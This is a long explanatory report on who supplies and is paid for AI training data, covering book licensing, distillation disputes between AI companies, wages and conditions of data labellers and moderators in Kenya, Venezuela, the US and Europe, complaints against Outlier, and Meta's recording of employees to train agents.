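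Licences could also protect the largest AI companies from competition. At $5,000 a title, 500,000 books would cost $2.5 billion. Anthropic or Google could afford that, but a university laboratory or a start-up like Ross couldn't. Longpre and colleagues similarly note that websites that block crawlers shut out academics and non-profit archives as well as companies. Companies that crawled the sites before the restrictions can keep the data they collected.

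This is a serious objection to treating copyright as a way of paying writers. The Bartz settlement only partly supports it, because publishers will take a large share but authors will also receive hundreds of millions of dollars, and without copyright they would have got nothing. The objection is weaker for writers who publish their own books, since they have no publisher to hand the right to. It also leaves out people who don't want to be paid. A poet who hates the idea of a machine being trained on her work gains something from a right to refuse, even if it never earns her money, provided she still holds it. Doctorow would rather let creative workers bargain collectively. Other critics want disclosure laws or a compulsory licence fee.

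### When rivals copy the models

AI companies also complain about being copied. A developer can ask a competitor's model millions of questions, save the answers and train its own model to imitate them. Engineers call this distillation, and it is a cheap way to acquire abilities that took the competitor years to develop. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

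Many people pointed out that the accusers had trained on other people's writing without asking. The companies reply that the cases differ because their customers accept terms that forbid using the models' answers to build a competing model, and because the accounts in Anthropic's complaint were fraudulent. Anthropic also says that a copied model may lack the original's safeguards and so could help someone build a weapon.

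Many websites also have terms that forbid scraping, which weakens the point about terms. In its lawsuit, Reddit accuses Anthropic of breaking such a rule. The argument about safeguards may be a good reason to prevent distillation, but it has nothing to do with who owns the answers.

The Ross case supports a better defence. Training a chatbot on Claude's answers produces another chatbot that competes with Claude for customers, whereas training one on a novel doesn't produce another novel as directly. But US copyright requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025 in Thaler v. Perlmutter, so Anthropic probably has no copyright in most of what Claude writes. It has to rely on its contract with users and on shutting down accounts.

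The companies' legal position is therefore more consistent than their critics admit, but their moral complaint is harder to distinguish from the authors'. Anthropic objects that somebody used its costly work without permission to make a cheaper substitute, and the gardener objects to 500 new guides to tomatoes for much the same reason. A rival that pays for its accounts has at least bought the answers it trains on.

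### Permission, payment and who bears the loss

Few of the people whose writing is in these collections agreed to its use for training. The absence of a block in robots.txt is poor evidence of consent, since many writers don't control the file or know it exists. Authors who accepted the HarperCollins offer did agree.

Most writers have received nothing. The exceptions are the copyright owners of books on the Bartz list, people covered by the minority of licences that share the money, and staff journalists, whose employers had already paid them to write their articles.

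Developers depend on published writing as a whole, but the experiment by Fan and colleagues suggests they would lose little if any one ordinary website disappeared.

Some writers have lost income, though not always the ones whose work was copied. In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou (2024) found that after ChatGPT's release, freelancers on the hiring site Upwork in the occupations most exposed to it, such as copy-editing, got about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less. Paying for copied works would compensate a novelist whose books were used in training, even if their sales hadn't fallen, but not a copy-editor who had lost clients to a chatbot and never published anything.

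## Paid data work, its wages and its workers' demands

Data work is paid human labour that makes, labels, checks or moderates data for AI. It includes drawing boxes around cars in photographs, choosing the better of two chatbot answers, and reading violent posts so that software can learn to recognise similar ones. Some of it may go to people who have lost work to AI, such as a copy-editor who loses clients to a chatbot and then takes a job correcting one. Data workers agree to the work and are paid for it, so complaints about copying without permission mostly don't apply to them. Critics instead accuse the companies of exploiting them.

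AI developers buy this labour in two main ways. Outsourcing companies such as Sama and Teleperformance employ staff in offices. Platforms such as Outlier and Remotasks, both owned by the American company Scale AI, offer tasks online to people they class as independent contractors.

### From the client's instructions to the worker's pay

Suppose a developer's chatbot gives poor advice about bicycle repair. The developer sends a platform 5,000 questions, each with two possible answers, and instructions for choosing the better one. For example, accuracy matters more than tone, and an answer that could cause an accident always loses. The platform sets a price and a time limit for each task and releases the tasks in batches.

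On Outlier, many workers see the same batch of tasks, and whoever clicks on a task first gets it. Workers don't know when the next batch will come, and Outlier doesn't pay them for waiting. *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (Carrer, 2026) describes these conditions, drawing on 35 interviews with European workers conducted by DiPLab, a research group that studies platform labour, and the technical collective Reversing.Works. The usual limit was about 20 minutes a task, and workers who ran over it got half the pay.

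A worker reads two answers to a question about bicycles, marks the better one and explains why. Software then checks the work. Platforms commonly mix in questions whose answers they already know, or give one question to several people and flag anyone who disagrees with the rest. The second method can penalise expertise. A mechanic who knows that a popular tip is dangerous may fail the check because four other workers think it is fine.

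If the work passes, the platform credits the worker's account. If it fails, she may lose the payment or access to the project. On some Outlier projects, software also inspects images of the worker's screen. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, under Outlier's policy, a single image can be enough to suspend an account or withhold pay in severe cases. The article does not quote an appeal process.

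The developer uses the labels in post-training, but the worker may never learn who the developer was. Most of the Venezuelan workers in a study by Julián Posada, a sociologist at Yale, didn't know whom they were working for or why, according to Democracy Now!'s *Platform Extractivism* (2026). They saw only the tasks, and Posada said that "the algorithm here is the manager".

### What OpenAI paid and what Kenyan workers received

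In January 2023, Billy Perrigo's investigation for *Time* magazine reported both what OpenAI paid for data labelling and what the workers received, two figures rarely published together. OpenAI needed labelled examples to build a filter that could detect descriptions of violence and sexual abuse. From November 2021 it sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, whose workers in Kenya read and labelled them.

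OpenAI's contracts with Sama were worth about $200,000 in total and set a rate of $12.50 an hour. The labellers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour after tax, or 11–16% of what OpenAI paid. Sama told *Time* that the rate also had to cover its buildings, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders, and that workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour, which would be 30% of the rate. Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months early.

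The labellers' wages were a small part of the $12.50 price, which matters when companies say they can't afford to pay more. The rest wasn't all profit, since it had to cover costs such as an office in Nairobi.

Outsiders can mostly see only what a platform's workers earn and what investors think the company is worth. According to *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026), Meta bought 49% of Scale AI for $14.8 billion in June 2025, which implies a value of about $30 billion for the whole company. The price reflects expected future profits and whatever else Meta wanted from the deal, so it can't be used to work out how much of a client's payment for a task reaches the worker.

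### A Venezuelan family on Hive and Remotasks

Posada's book *Platform Extractivism*, published in October 2026, is the fullest account of how data work fits into a household's life. He became interested in Venezuela around 2018, when a colleague, Florian Schmidt, was using web traffic rankings to see where visitors to data work sites came from. India and the Philippines were prominent, as expected given their large outsourcing industries, but so was Venezuela, and nobody knew why, Posada told Hendrix (2026) in *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them*. The pandemic then stopped him from travelling, so he did the research online.

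He interviewed 38 data workers and analysed web traffic and the instructions that annotators received. Traffic can show which countries visitors come from but not what they earn. The instructions record what clients wanted, and the interviews cover how people lived on the work. The 38 workers were people he could reach online and aren't a representative sample of Venezuelan data workers, so the interviews are better evidence of how the arrangement works than of average pay.

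An excerpt in *Data Work and Platform Extractivism* (Posada, 2026) follows María, an administrative technician, her husband Rogelio, a computer science teacher, and their two children. The family had moved to Colombia to escape Venezuela's economic crisis. Both parents lost their income when the pandemic began, and the family returned to Venezuela, where they had very little. A friend told them about two platforms, Hive and Remotasks, that paid in dollars.

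Their 13-year-old son was the first to start. He opened an account on Hive and labelled images of cars, signs and roads on an old laptop that the government had distributed to schoolchildren. He earned 18 cents. Rogelio then made just over $2 on his first day and moved it to PayPal to check that the money was real. Soon the whole family was working. The children, whose schools had closed, specialised in roads, María in supermarket products and Rogelio in warehouse goods.

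In December 2020 they found a better-paid task called "Beast Mode", which involved labelling objects in apartments filmed from ground level. They earned $20 from it in one day, their best result. In early 2021 Beast Mode disappeared from Hive, Remotasks stopped paying hourly wages, and pay for the remaining tasks fell sharply. By summer their weekly earnings on Hive were below $5, the minimum they could withdraw.

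*Navigating Digital Currencies* (Posada, 2024) describes how workers in Venezuela relied on a chain of companies and individuals to turn digital payments into money they could use. Posada also calls the platforms a viable way for many people to earn dollars during extreme inflation. One family told him they were grateful for the income, though they could no longer live on it.

### Why Posada speaks of extractivism

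Posada uses the word "extractivism" to connect data work with Latin America's longer history of losing labour and resources to richer countries. The word came from Latin American writing about mines and plantations. "Exploitation" would also cover the low pay and the sudden cuts, but it describes a relationship between workers and whoever profits from their labour, and could apply equally to a badly paid cleaner in London.

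According to a summary published by Data & Society, Posada said in a talk that AI takes from communities, including their knowledge and resources, as well as from individual workers. The family's story suggests what those resources might be. Venezuela had trained Rogelio to teach computer science and given his son a computer. The parents supplied the room, electricity and internet connection, and the children worked during hours they would normally have spent at school, but Hive paid only for accepted labels.

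Posada also argues that platforms depend on economic crisis. According to his publisher's summary of *Platform Extractivism*, they capitalised on instability and targeted vulnerable people. The economic mechanism is plausible. When inflation erodes the value of a teacher's salary, $2 a day in a stable currency becomes attractive, and as more such teachers sign up, a platform can cut its rates without running out of workers.

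The family's story supports the first half of the claim better than the second. They heard about Hive from a friend, which doesn't suggest that anyone targeted them. Evidence of targeting would have to show that a platform aimed its recruitment at Venezuela or lowered its prices because of the crisis. The comparison with mining is also limited because labour doesn't run out like ore, and the family still wanted the work when it went away.

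Whether a platform needs a national crisis is a further question, since people in rich countries also do data work for low pay.

### Fifteen dollars an hour in the United States

For the Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a union of Alphabet workers and the campaign group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 in depth. The median wage was $15 an hour and the median week had 29 paid hours, which comes to $22,620 over 52 weeks. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, and 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities.

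The hourly figure leaves out unpaid time spent waiting for tasks. About two-thirds of the respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% had arrangements that paid for this time. Someone who is paid for 29 hours at $15 an hour and spends another eight unpaid hours waiting earns $435 for 37 hours, or about $11.76 an hour.

A union has an interest in finding low wages, and workers with grievances may have been more willing to take part. With only 160 respondents, the percentages are rough. Still, this evidence weakens the idea that low-paid data work requires hyperinflation. Workers may accept low pay simply because they need money and can't easily find steadier work.

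The survey also raises doubts about the quality of the work. Of the respondents, 87% said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained to do. More than half of those with a target time for each task thought it was often too short to do the work accurately.

### Contracts that moderators had to ask for

A group of moderators in Africa used the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, to find out what they had signed. The law lets people request a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Moderators in Kenya and Nigeria could use it because Teleperformance has its headquarters in Paris and Sama has offices in the Netherlands.

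*Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues, 2026) reports on five workers who sent such requests with the researchers' support between November 2024 and March 2025. Three had worked for Teleperformance and two for Sama. Both companies first said that Kenyan law applied, then sent part of the material. One of Teleperformance's replies contained a broken link, and another linked to payslips on a system that two of the former employees could no longer access. Four of the five workers eventually received a contract or a letter of appointment.

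Teleperformance gave one moderator the title "Swahili customer representative grade A" and said orally that the job was translation. The work included moderating content and training new staff, and it exposed the moderator to disturbing material. None of the documents mentioned traumatic content. At Sama, a page missing from a confidentiality agreement contained eight of its 17 clauses. The full agreement lasted for five years after the job ended and was broad enough to stop workers from discussing their own hours and performance targets.

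The documents also list salaries. Teleperformance paid 30,000 and 36,000 Kenyan shillings a month, including a housing allowance, for weeks of 45 to 48 hours. Sama paid 40,000 plus a 20,000 allowance. At about 130 shillings to the dollar, this is roughly $1.10 to $1.40 an hour at Teleperformance and $2.40 at Sama, before tax and bonuses. Bonuses could add as much as 20%, but the contracts didn't specify the targets, and some workers said they met them and received no bonus.

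One Sama worker's contract was renewed twice for a year each time, then for one week, then for three months. Workers with a week left on a contract can't easily complain about a missing bonus.

Tighanimine and colleagues don't claim that five people represent the industry. Their evidence is valuable because it comes from the employers' files, whereas most studies rely on workers' memories. Five of the workers' co-authors belong to the African Content Moderators Union, so the researchers had a side in the dispute, but that doesn't change the terms of the contracts.

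Outside pressure has had some effect at Sama. The company met none of the thresholds in its first assessment by Fairwork, a project that scores employers on pay and conditions. Sama then made 24 policy changes and scored 5 out of 10 in 2023, but its score fell to 3 in the next assessment.

### Specialists who earn much more

Models can now do many simpler labelling tasks, so developers increasingly want programmers, doctors and lawyers to write problems and judge the answers. Reported rates for these specialists ranged from $20 to $200 an hour in 2026. Developers find some of them through companies such as Mercor.

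A cardiologist who earns $150 an hour correcting a chatbot in the evenings has another income and can leave whenever she likes, so it would be odd to call her pay exploitative. She may still object that the developer pays her only for her hours but can use her knowledge indefinitely, perhaps in a product that competes with her. But medical professors also sell their knowledge by the hour, and she can refuse the work if she thinks it pays too little.

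Many skilled trainers have less choice. Outlier advertised up to $30 or $40 an hour, and AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a man in Brighton who answered an advertisement in December 2024 because he needed money before starting a PhD. Most of the workers DiPLab interviewed had university degrees and lived in expensive countries. They earned an average of about €1,200 a month, which according to Carrer is 30% less than the cost of living. The average doesn't account for hours worked, and a student might be content with €1,200 for a part-time job.

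How far a worker's real hourly pay falls below the advertised rate depends on the rules for waiting time and for tasks that run over the time limit. Suppose a biologist whose rate is $40 an hour spends ten hours on tasks in a week and another six hours waiting for them, unpaid. Two of the ten hours go to tasks that run over the limit, so she gets half pay for those. She earns $360 for 16 hours, or $22.50 an hour.

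Bonuses can push people to work very fast. Thomas Le Bonniec, a DiPLab researcher, told Reuters that workers described bonuses of $100 to $200 for finishing 200 tasks in 24 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026). That leaves about seven minutes per task for someone who works without a break, and less than five for someone who sleeps eight hours.

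The charge of exploitation therefore fits only some specialists, and their hourly rate is a poor way to tell which. It matters more whether they depend on the platform and how much of their time it pays for. Posada told Hendrix that the terms of gig work were spreading to doctors and lawyers, who may have to get used to income that stops without notice.

### The complaints against Outlier

On 27 October 2026 noyb, the privacy group that had fought Meta over AI training, filed five complaints against Scale AI over its treatment of Outlier workers. Two went to Austria's regulator and one each to the regulators of France, Italy and the Netherlands. Rijo explains that Scale has no main office in the European Union, so no single regulator takes the lead, and the workers each complained in their own country. In *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, noyb says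 that Outlier has more than 900,000 freelancers and that Scale's customers include Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

The complaints make three allegations:

- Outlier's website runs trackers that send information about workers to companies such as TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook. Reuters saw filings that mentioned up to 19 trackers, and DiPLab found that the records from one could reconstruct a work session as a video.
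- Workers have to send identity documents and video of their faces to a verification company, Persona, and must repeat the check without being told why.
- Four workers asked for copies of their data between December 2025 and May 2026 and got no answer.

Scale called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate" the next day. It said it discloses its practices and requires workers' consent for them, and that its tools prevent fraud, protect clients' secrets and ensure correct payment, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). It also said it doesn't sell workers' personal data or use it to train customers' models. No regulator has ruled on the complaints.

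Some of these reasons are good. A client who pays for a chemist's judgement has a fair interest in knowing that it came from a chemist and not a chatbot, but that doesn't explain why an advertising network would need to know which page the chemist was on.

Scale's appeal to consent is harder to accept. On certain projects, a separate Outlier tool captures an image of a worker's screen about once a minute. The company says in its notice about this tool that it doesn't rely on consent under the GDPR, as Popular AI points out. It relies on legitimate interest, the legal ground Meta used for its users' posts. Workers may refuse the recording, but then they can't do paid sessions on those projects. The notice covers only the screen tool, so it doesn't settle whether workers validly agreed to the trackers or the face checks.

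If the complaints are right, Outlier pays workers for their answers but not for the record it also collects of how they work. Companies have begun to make similar recordings of salaried staff.

### Agreement, gain and loss

Most data workers agree to the work, but their agreement often covers less than it appears to. The moderator in Kenya accepted a translation job and was given moderation work instead. María's son was 13, too young to give informed consent. An Outlier worker knows what a task pays but can't know how many tasks there will be next week, which matters more to her income.

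Developers clearly gain from this work. A few thousand comparisons can change how a model answers millions of people, and OpenAI's $200,000 contracts helped build a filter for one of the most widely used products in the world. The contribution of a single worker's labels is much harder to determine.

Data work damages some workers' health. Michael Geoffrey Asia, a Kenyan, spent eight hours a day describing pornography frame by frame for a data company. He then worked a second job playing a sexual chatbot for lonely strangers. He told Koebler (*'AI Is African Intelligence'*, 2026) that he developed insomnia, post-traumatic stress and sexual problems that damaged his marriage. One man's account can't show how common such injuries are, but Tighanimine and colleagues cite a substantial body of research on the psychological harm of moderation. Only 23% of the American workers had health insurance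 through their employer, so few would have had much help with such harm.

The American respondents also worried about their future work. Just over half thought they were training AI to replace other people, and 36% thought it would replace them personally.

### Does data work pay better than the alternatives?

Defenders of the industry argue that data workers choose these jobs because the other jobs available are worse. The evidence on pay is uneven, and the rows below mix hourly and monthly income, some before tax and some after.

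| Workers | Pay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Venezuelan platform workers, lowest reported | $0.50 an hour | Democracy Now! |
| Moderators at Teleperformance in Kenya | about $1.10–$1.40 an hour | calculated from Tighanimine and colleagues |
| Sama's labellers for OpenAI, after tax | $1.32–$2 an hour | *Time* |
| Moderators at Sama | about $2.40 an hour | calculated from Tighanimine and colleagues |
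| US data workers, median | $15 an hour | Communications Workers of America |
| European Outlier workers, average | about €1,200 a month | Carrer |

The argument is strong in Venezuela, where the monthly minimum wage was worth about $2.50 after a rise in May 2021. Rogelio had earned nearly that much on his first day. Few people could live on the minimum wage alone, and many had other income, but the difference in pay helps explain why a teacher would label warehouse goods.

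How Kenyan data workers' pay compares with other local wages depends on the job chosen for comparison. Even the lowest Teleperformance salary was well above the legal minimum for a general labourer in Nairobi, which was about 15,000 to 16,000 shillings a month from 2022 to 2025, before a housing allowance. But the minimum for a receptionist in the city was $1.52 an hour when Sama was working for OpenAI, according to *Time*, and Sama's most junior labellers took home less than that. A worker who can judge political content in several languages might reasonably compare her pay with an office worker's.

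A wage of $15 an hour is about twice the US federal minimum, though several states require at least that much. If the law counted unpaid waiting time, some workers' hourly pay would fall below those states' minimums.

Even where workers are better off with the job than without it, the pay isn't necessarily fair. After a flood, a shopkeeper might charge $50 for a bottle of water. A thirsty customer who buys it is better off, but most people would think the shopkeeper had taken advantage. Critics say the same of a company that pays $2 a day because inflation has destroyed other wages. Hive didn't cause Venezuela's crisis, but a company can take unfair advantage of a crisis it didn't cause.

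A stronger defence is that higher wages would put people out of work. The OpenAI contracts suggest that there was room to pay more. Doubling the labellers' take-home pay would have added between $1.32 and $2, plus some tax, to an hourly rate of $12.50. On contracts worth $200,000, that is about $21,000 to $32,000 if labellers worked every billed hour, which OpenAI could have afforded. Economic theory also suggests that a moderate rise needn't reduce the number of jobs when one buyer is powerful enough to hold wages down.

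But companies can move the work to other countries. Scale AI stopped operating in Kenya and Nigeria without warning workers or paying them, according to Tighanimine and colleagues. A country that raised wages alone might lose the work to one that hadn't, and a union with members in only one country faces the same risk.

### Workers organise across borders

In Kenya, the Data Labelers Association, whose secretary general is Asia, campaigns for better pay and benefits, mental health care and an end to harsh confidentiality agreements. Koebler described a recruitment event in a Nairobi park in February 2026 at which one speaker compared today's technology companies with the Imperial British East Africa Company. Nearly everyone Koebler met in the city had done data labelling or moderation, or knew someone who had.

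Platform workers are difficult to organise because they work alone, may not know who their colleagues are and compete for the same tasks. Clara (a pseudonym), a former Outlier worker, told the Italian magazine IrpiMedia that she hurried through each task for fear that others would take the next one.

Data Workers United, a new international network, held its first event online in late November 2026, and more than a hundred people came. Dachwitz (2026), in *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte*, reports that data workers from countries including Argentina, Brazil, Kenya, Germany and the United States are behind the network, along with the research institute DAIR and the Berlin organisation Superrr. A worker from Venezuela advised newcomers to start by talking to others and collecting information. Some participants wanted more recognition for their work.

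DAIR helped set up Data Workers' Inquiry, in which workers research their own workplaces and publish the results as essays, comics and films. In a recent contribution, Susana Opazo of Chile described filming her housework so that a company could train robots on the recordings.

The network's members point to some successes. Employees of TikTok and of the outsourcing firms Majorel and Telus have formed works councils in Germany, and moderators in Spain have gone on strike. Those workers had employers and often shared an office, unlike freelancers on Outlier. If a few thousand of Outlier's 900,000 freelancers went on strike, the others might simply get more tasks.

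Data Workers United plans to spend two years building the network, offering training and supporting labour disputes, and hopes to hold a world congress in autumn 2027. Its funding comes from a philanthropic organisation linked to eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife, Pam. This lets it start without charging dues to people who may earn a few dollars a day, but it will need other income if the funding ends before members can pay for it.

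## Employees' work recorded to train AI agents

In 2026 Meta began recording its salaried staff at their computers, much as Outlier records its freelancers. Many of the staff concluded that they were training their replacements. The idea that machines are built by copying workers goes back about 200 years, and two theories of how and why this happens can be tested against what Meta did.

### Babbage's engine and Taylor's slide rules

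In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony had to produce enormous tables of logarithms, and he divided the job among three groups. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, a second group turned them into numerical instructions, and 60 to 80 people did the sums. Most of this last group knew little arithmetic beyond addition and subtraction.

They didn't need more, because a table can be built from the differences between its entries. The gaps between the squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 are 3, 5 and 7, each 2 more than the one before. Adding 2 to 7 gives the next gap, 9, and adding 9 to 16 gives the next square, 25, without any multiplication. The English mathematician Charles Babbage saw that a machine could do these additions, and in the 1820s he began building his Difference Engine to do the work of the third group.

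In *The Eye of the Master* (2023), the philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli traces this idea from Babbage through Karl Marx, who read Babbage, to modern AI. He argues that machines copy the way people have already organised their work, and that AI imitates this collective labour more than it imitates the brain. If he is right, people will usually have divided a task into simple steps before a machine takes it over, and the machine will follow those steps. A machine that did a job in a way no workforce ever had would be evidence against his argument. DeepMind's AlphaZero comes close to being an example, because in 2017 it learned chess by playing against itself without studying human games, though chess is not much like office work.

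Harry Braverman, an American writer who had trained as a coppersmith, was more interested in why managers want such machines. His *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) discusses Frederick Taylor, the engineer known for timing factory workers with a stopwatch. A skilled machinist used to judge how fast to run a lathe, and his foreman couldn't easily tell whether he was going slowly on purpose. After 26 years of experiments, Taylor and his colleagues had made slide rules that could calculate the speed instead. Office staff could now set it, and a less skilled man could run the lathe.

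Braverman's argument has three steps, and any one of them can fail. First, management collects what skilled workers know. Second, that knowledge lets management get the same work done by fewer or lower-paid people. Third, management makes that change, and skilled workers lose jobs, pay or control. The third step is the least certain, because a company whose costs fall may sell more and hire more.

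After the Second World War, engineers at General Electric and elsewhere tried recording machinists' work on magnetic tape. The tape captured the movements of a machine while a machinist made a part, and could then control the machine to make copies. In *Forces of Production* (1984), the historian David Noble describes how managers came to prefer a rival system, in which engineers wrote the instructions in an office. He argues that managers disliked the recordings partly because they still needed a machinist to record each new part.

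### What Meta recorded

Meta called its programme the Model Capability Initiative, or MCI. Meta's models were good at coding but bad at ordinary computer use, such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts. Alexandr Wang, whom Meta put in charge of its superintelligence team in 2025, had said a year earlier that a lack of data was the biggest obstacle to many of the abilities he wanted to build.

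Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told staff that Meta was working towards a company where "our agents primarily do the work" and people direct and review them, according to the Reuters report in BusinessWorld. He wanted agents to detect where people had stepped in and do better next time. For example, if an agent files an expense claim under "travel" and an employee changes it to "meals", her correction can become training data.

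Meta said that it would use the recordings only to train models and never to assess performance, that the tool ran only on work-related apps and websites, and that safeguards protected "sensitive content". It didn't explain what the tool would leave out. Gmail was on the approved list, and Bosworth suggested that anyone with concerns avoid checking personal email at work. When an employee asked about opting out, he replied, "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop", according to Platformer. Meta excluded its European staff because of privacy and labour laws there.

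### The "Employee Data Extraction Factory"

Employees started a petition demanding that Meta stop collecting such data from staff, contractors and interns. In the text, which appears in reasonableklout's post *Petition against Meta's employee training data collection for ML models*, they accuse leaders of letting executives opt out and of failing to produce a completed privacy review when staff asked for one. Bosworth had said the project passed a review of "the usual kind".

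On 12 May, Meta staff at several US offices found flyers calling MCI an "Employee Data Extraction Factory" in meeting rooms, in toilets and on vending machines. The flyers cited the US law that protects workers who organise, according to The Next Web's *Meta employees protest new mouse-tracking software days before mass layoffs* (2026). In Britain, Meta employees had begun a union drive. Quartz reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended the programme at a staff meeting, saying that models improve by watching skilled people work.

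On 20 May Meta laid off about 8,000 people, roughly 10% of its staff. In June it made concessions, letting employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. Entrepreneur's *Meta Moves Forward With Its Controversial Plan to Track Employees* adds that they could ask to leave the programme entirely, while Quartz reported that Meta had stopped short of broad opt-outs. Both reports can be true if Meta decided requests case by case.

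The safeguards failed within weeks. On 18 June Meta found that more employees could see MCI data than it had intended. It responded within four hours, but the fix was incomplete, according to SQ Magazine. The exposed material included private conversations, transcriptions and performance data, and one employee said it also included tax and medical records. Meta rated the incident 2 on a scale from 0 (most serious) to 5.

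The exposed performance data shows why a promise about how a company will use recordings isn't enough to protect the people in them. Meta may still have kept its promise about assessments, since a snapshot of a manager's screen could easily contain somebody's review.

Meta paused the programme on 22 June while it investigated. A spokesperson said the company had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data, according to The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026). Business Standard reported that in mid-September MCI was still suspended but not cancelled, and that Meta indicated participation would be optional if it resumed. By then, more than 1,800 people had signed the petition, about 2% of the 78,865 people Meta employed before the layoffs, though signing a public protest just before job cuts takes some courage.

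### Part of the job, or something taken

Data collection from Meta's staff is difficult to describe as extraction, because the company's median employee earned more than $400,000 in 2024 and US law generally gives employers the copyright in what employees write for their jobs.

Suppose an accountant closes Meta's books every month. If her manager asked her to write a guide to the process, or to spend a week teaching it to a new colleague, few people would say he had taken anything from her. The company pays for her time and owns her laptop, and being recorded takes her less effort than writing the guide would. On this view, being recorded is one more duty that her salary already covers, even if she dislikes it.

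The opposite view is that Meta buys the accountant's work, while her skill remains hers. She may have learned her methods over 15 years at three other firms. In trade secret disputes, US courts similarly distinguish a company's secrets from the general skill a worker may take to her next job. If the accountant resigns, Meta normally has to hire someone else who can close the books, but if a model has learned to do it from her recordings, Meta can keep using her methods without paying anyone for them. She agreed to her salary before anyone mentioned using her work this way, and she couldn't refuse to let Meta do so.

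The second answer seems better for people who joined before MCI began. If a new employee knows about the recording and accepts the job, they have agreed to an exchange, so the company hasn't appropriated their data, though the exchange may still be unfair. The petitioners make both complaints when they accuse companies of trying to "exploit their employees by nonconsensually extracting their data". Meta's concessions mostly addressed consent, and those that journalists described didn't include extra pay. Recording someone's medical records goes beyond any reasonable account of the job.

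An opt-out also protects the accountant's privacy much better than her livelihood. If four colleagues do the same work and stay in the programme, a model can learn the process from them. Meta then loses very little if she refuses, for the same reason that one person's data is cheap when her neighbours have already shared theirs. An agreement that covered the whole team would give her more bargaining power.

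Employers monitored computers long before MCI, usually to catch misconduct or idleness. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Yale, told Reuters that logging keystrokes subjects office staff to a degree of real-time surveillance that delivery drivers and gig workers already experienced. MCI's recordings have a newer purpose, which Meta said was only to teach a machine to do what its employees do, not to judge them.

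Platformer compares this with Taylor's methods, which is only partly fair. Taylor had to understand metal cutting well enough to write rules for it, but Meta can train a model on the accountant's clicks without any manager learning how she closes the books. Braverman expected knowledge to move from workers to managers. Here it might instead move into a model that managers understand no better than they understood the accountant's work.

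### Work from past jobs

Some developers collect finished work instead of recordings. In January 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI and the data company Handshake AI were asking contractors to upload real work from current or former jobs, such as documents, spreadsheets and slides. One example was an itinerary for a yacht trip to the Bahamas. OpenAI wanted to compare its agents with human professionals on the same tasks, so the files served at least partly as tests.

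Unlike the Meta employees who objected to their employer's data collection, OpenAI's contractors agree to upload their past work and are paid for it. But perhaps nobody asked their former employers, which often own the files. OpenAI told contractors to remove confidential and personal information before uploading. This leaves a difficult judgement to people who are paid to upload, and a business plan may still contain confidential information after the names are deleted.

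In 2025 Business Insider reported that Elon Musk's company xAI had asked the workers who train its chatbot, Grok, to film their own faces so that Grok could learn to interpret expressions. More than 200 took part, and others declined. It is usually harder to refuse an employer than a stranger, but these workers did have a choice, which Meta's employees at first lacked.

### Whether the people recorded lose their jobs

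Meta's employees had good reason to suspect that the company wanted to replace many of them. Katie Paul's Reuters investigation, *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), describes Project OT, a plan from January under which AI would take over much of the daily work of thousands of people. Executives considered cutting many teams by as much as 60%, with layoffs in May and November. According to Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*, Meta confirmed the plan but said the 60% figure covered scenarios for certain teams and that moving people to other work was always an option. Zuckerberg called off planning for the November round the night before the May layoffs.

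The recordings almost certainly didn't cause the May layoffs. Reuters reported in March, before Meta announced MCI to its staff, that the company was planning large cuts, and Meta hasn't said whether it ever trained a model on what it collected. The first step of Braverman's argument fits the case, since Meta did try to collect what its workers knew, but nothing published so far shows that the recordings let Meta manage with fewer people.

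Meta's other agents did less than it had hoped. Code changes to its internal systems rose by 220% in a year, but changes that reached users as new or improved features rose by only 36%, according to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*. Major technical and security incidents rose by 40%, and staff spent 70% more time dealing with them. Zuckerberg said in July that agents hadn't improved as quickly as he expected, though he still predicted benefits within three to six months. These figures don't measure how well an agent trained on MCI data would work, and they are a poor guide to later agents.

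Pasquinelli's theory fits the plan less well. Babbage's machine took over a job Prony had already divided into small parts. Meta removed divisions between jobs when it reorganised work around agents that weren't yet good enough to do it, replacing teams of 10 to 20 specialists with groups of three to five people, all called "builders". The theory fits the recordings better, since they were meant to teach agents to use a computer as people do.

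Meta moved some of the engineers who stayed into writing software puzzles to train its models, and many called the work rote. This supports Braverman's claim that automation can make skilled work worse, even for workers who keep their jobs and salaries.

Customer support provides better evidence of what happens after a company trains AI on its employees' work. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,179 support workers at a software company. An AI system had learned from past conversations which replies tended to solve customers' problems, and it suggested similar replies to staff as they typed. Workers with the tool resolved 14% more problems an hour on average. Novices and less skilled workers improved by 34%, while the most experienced and skilled gained almost nothing.

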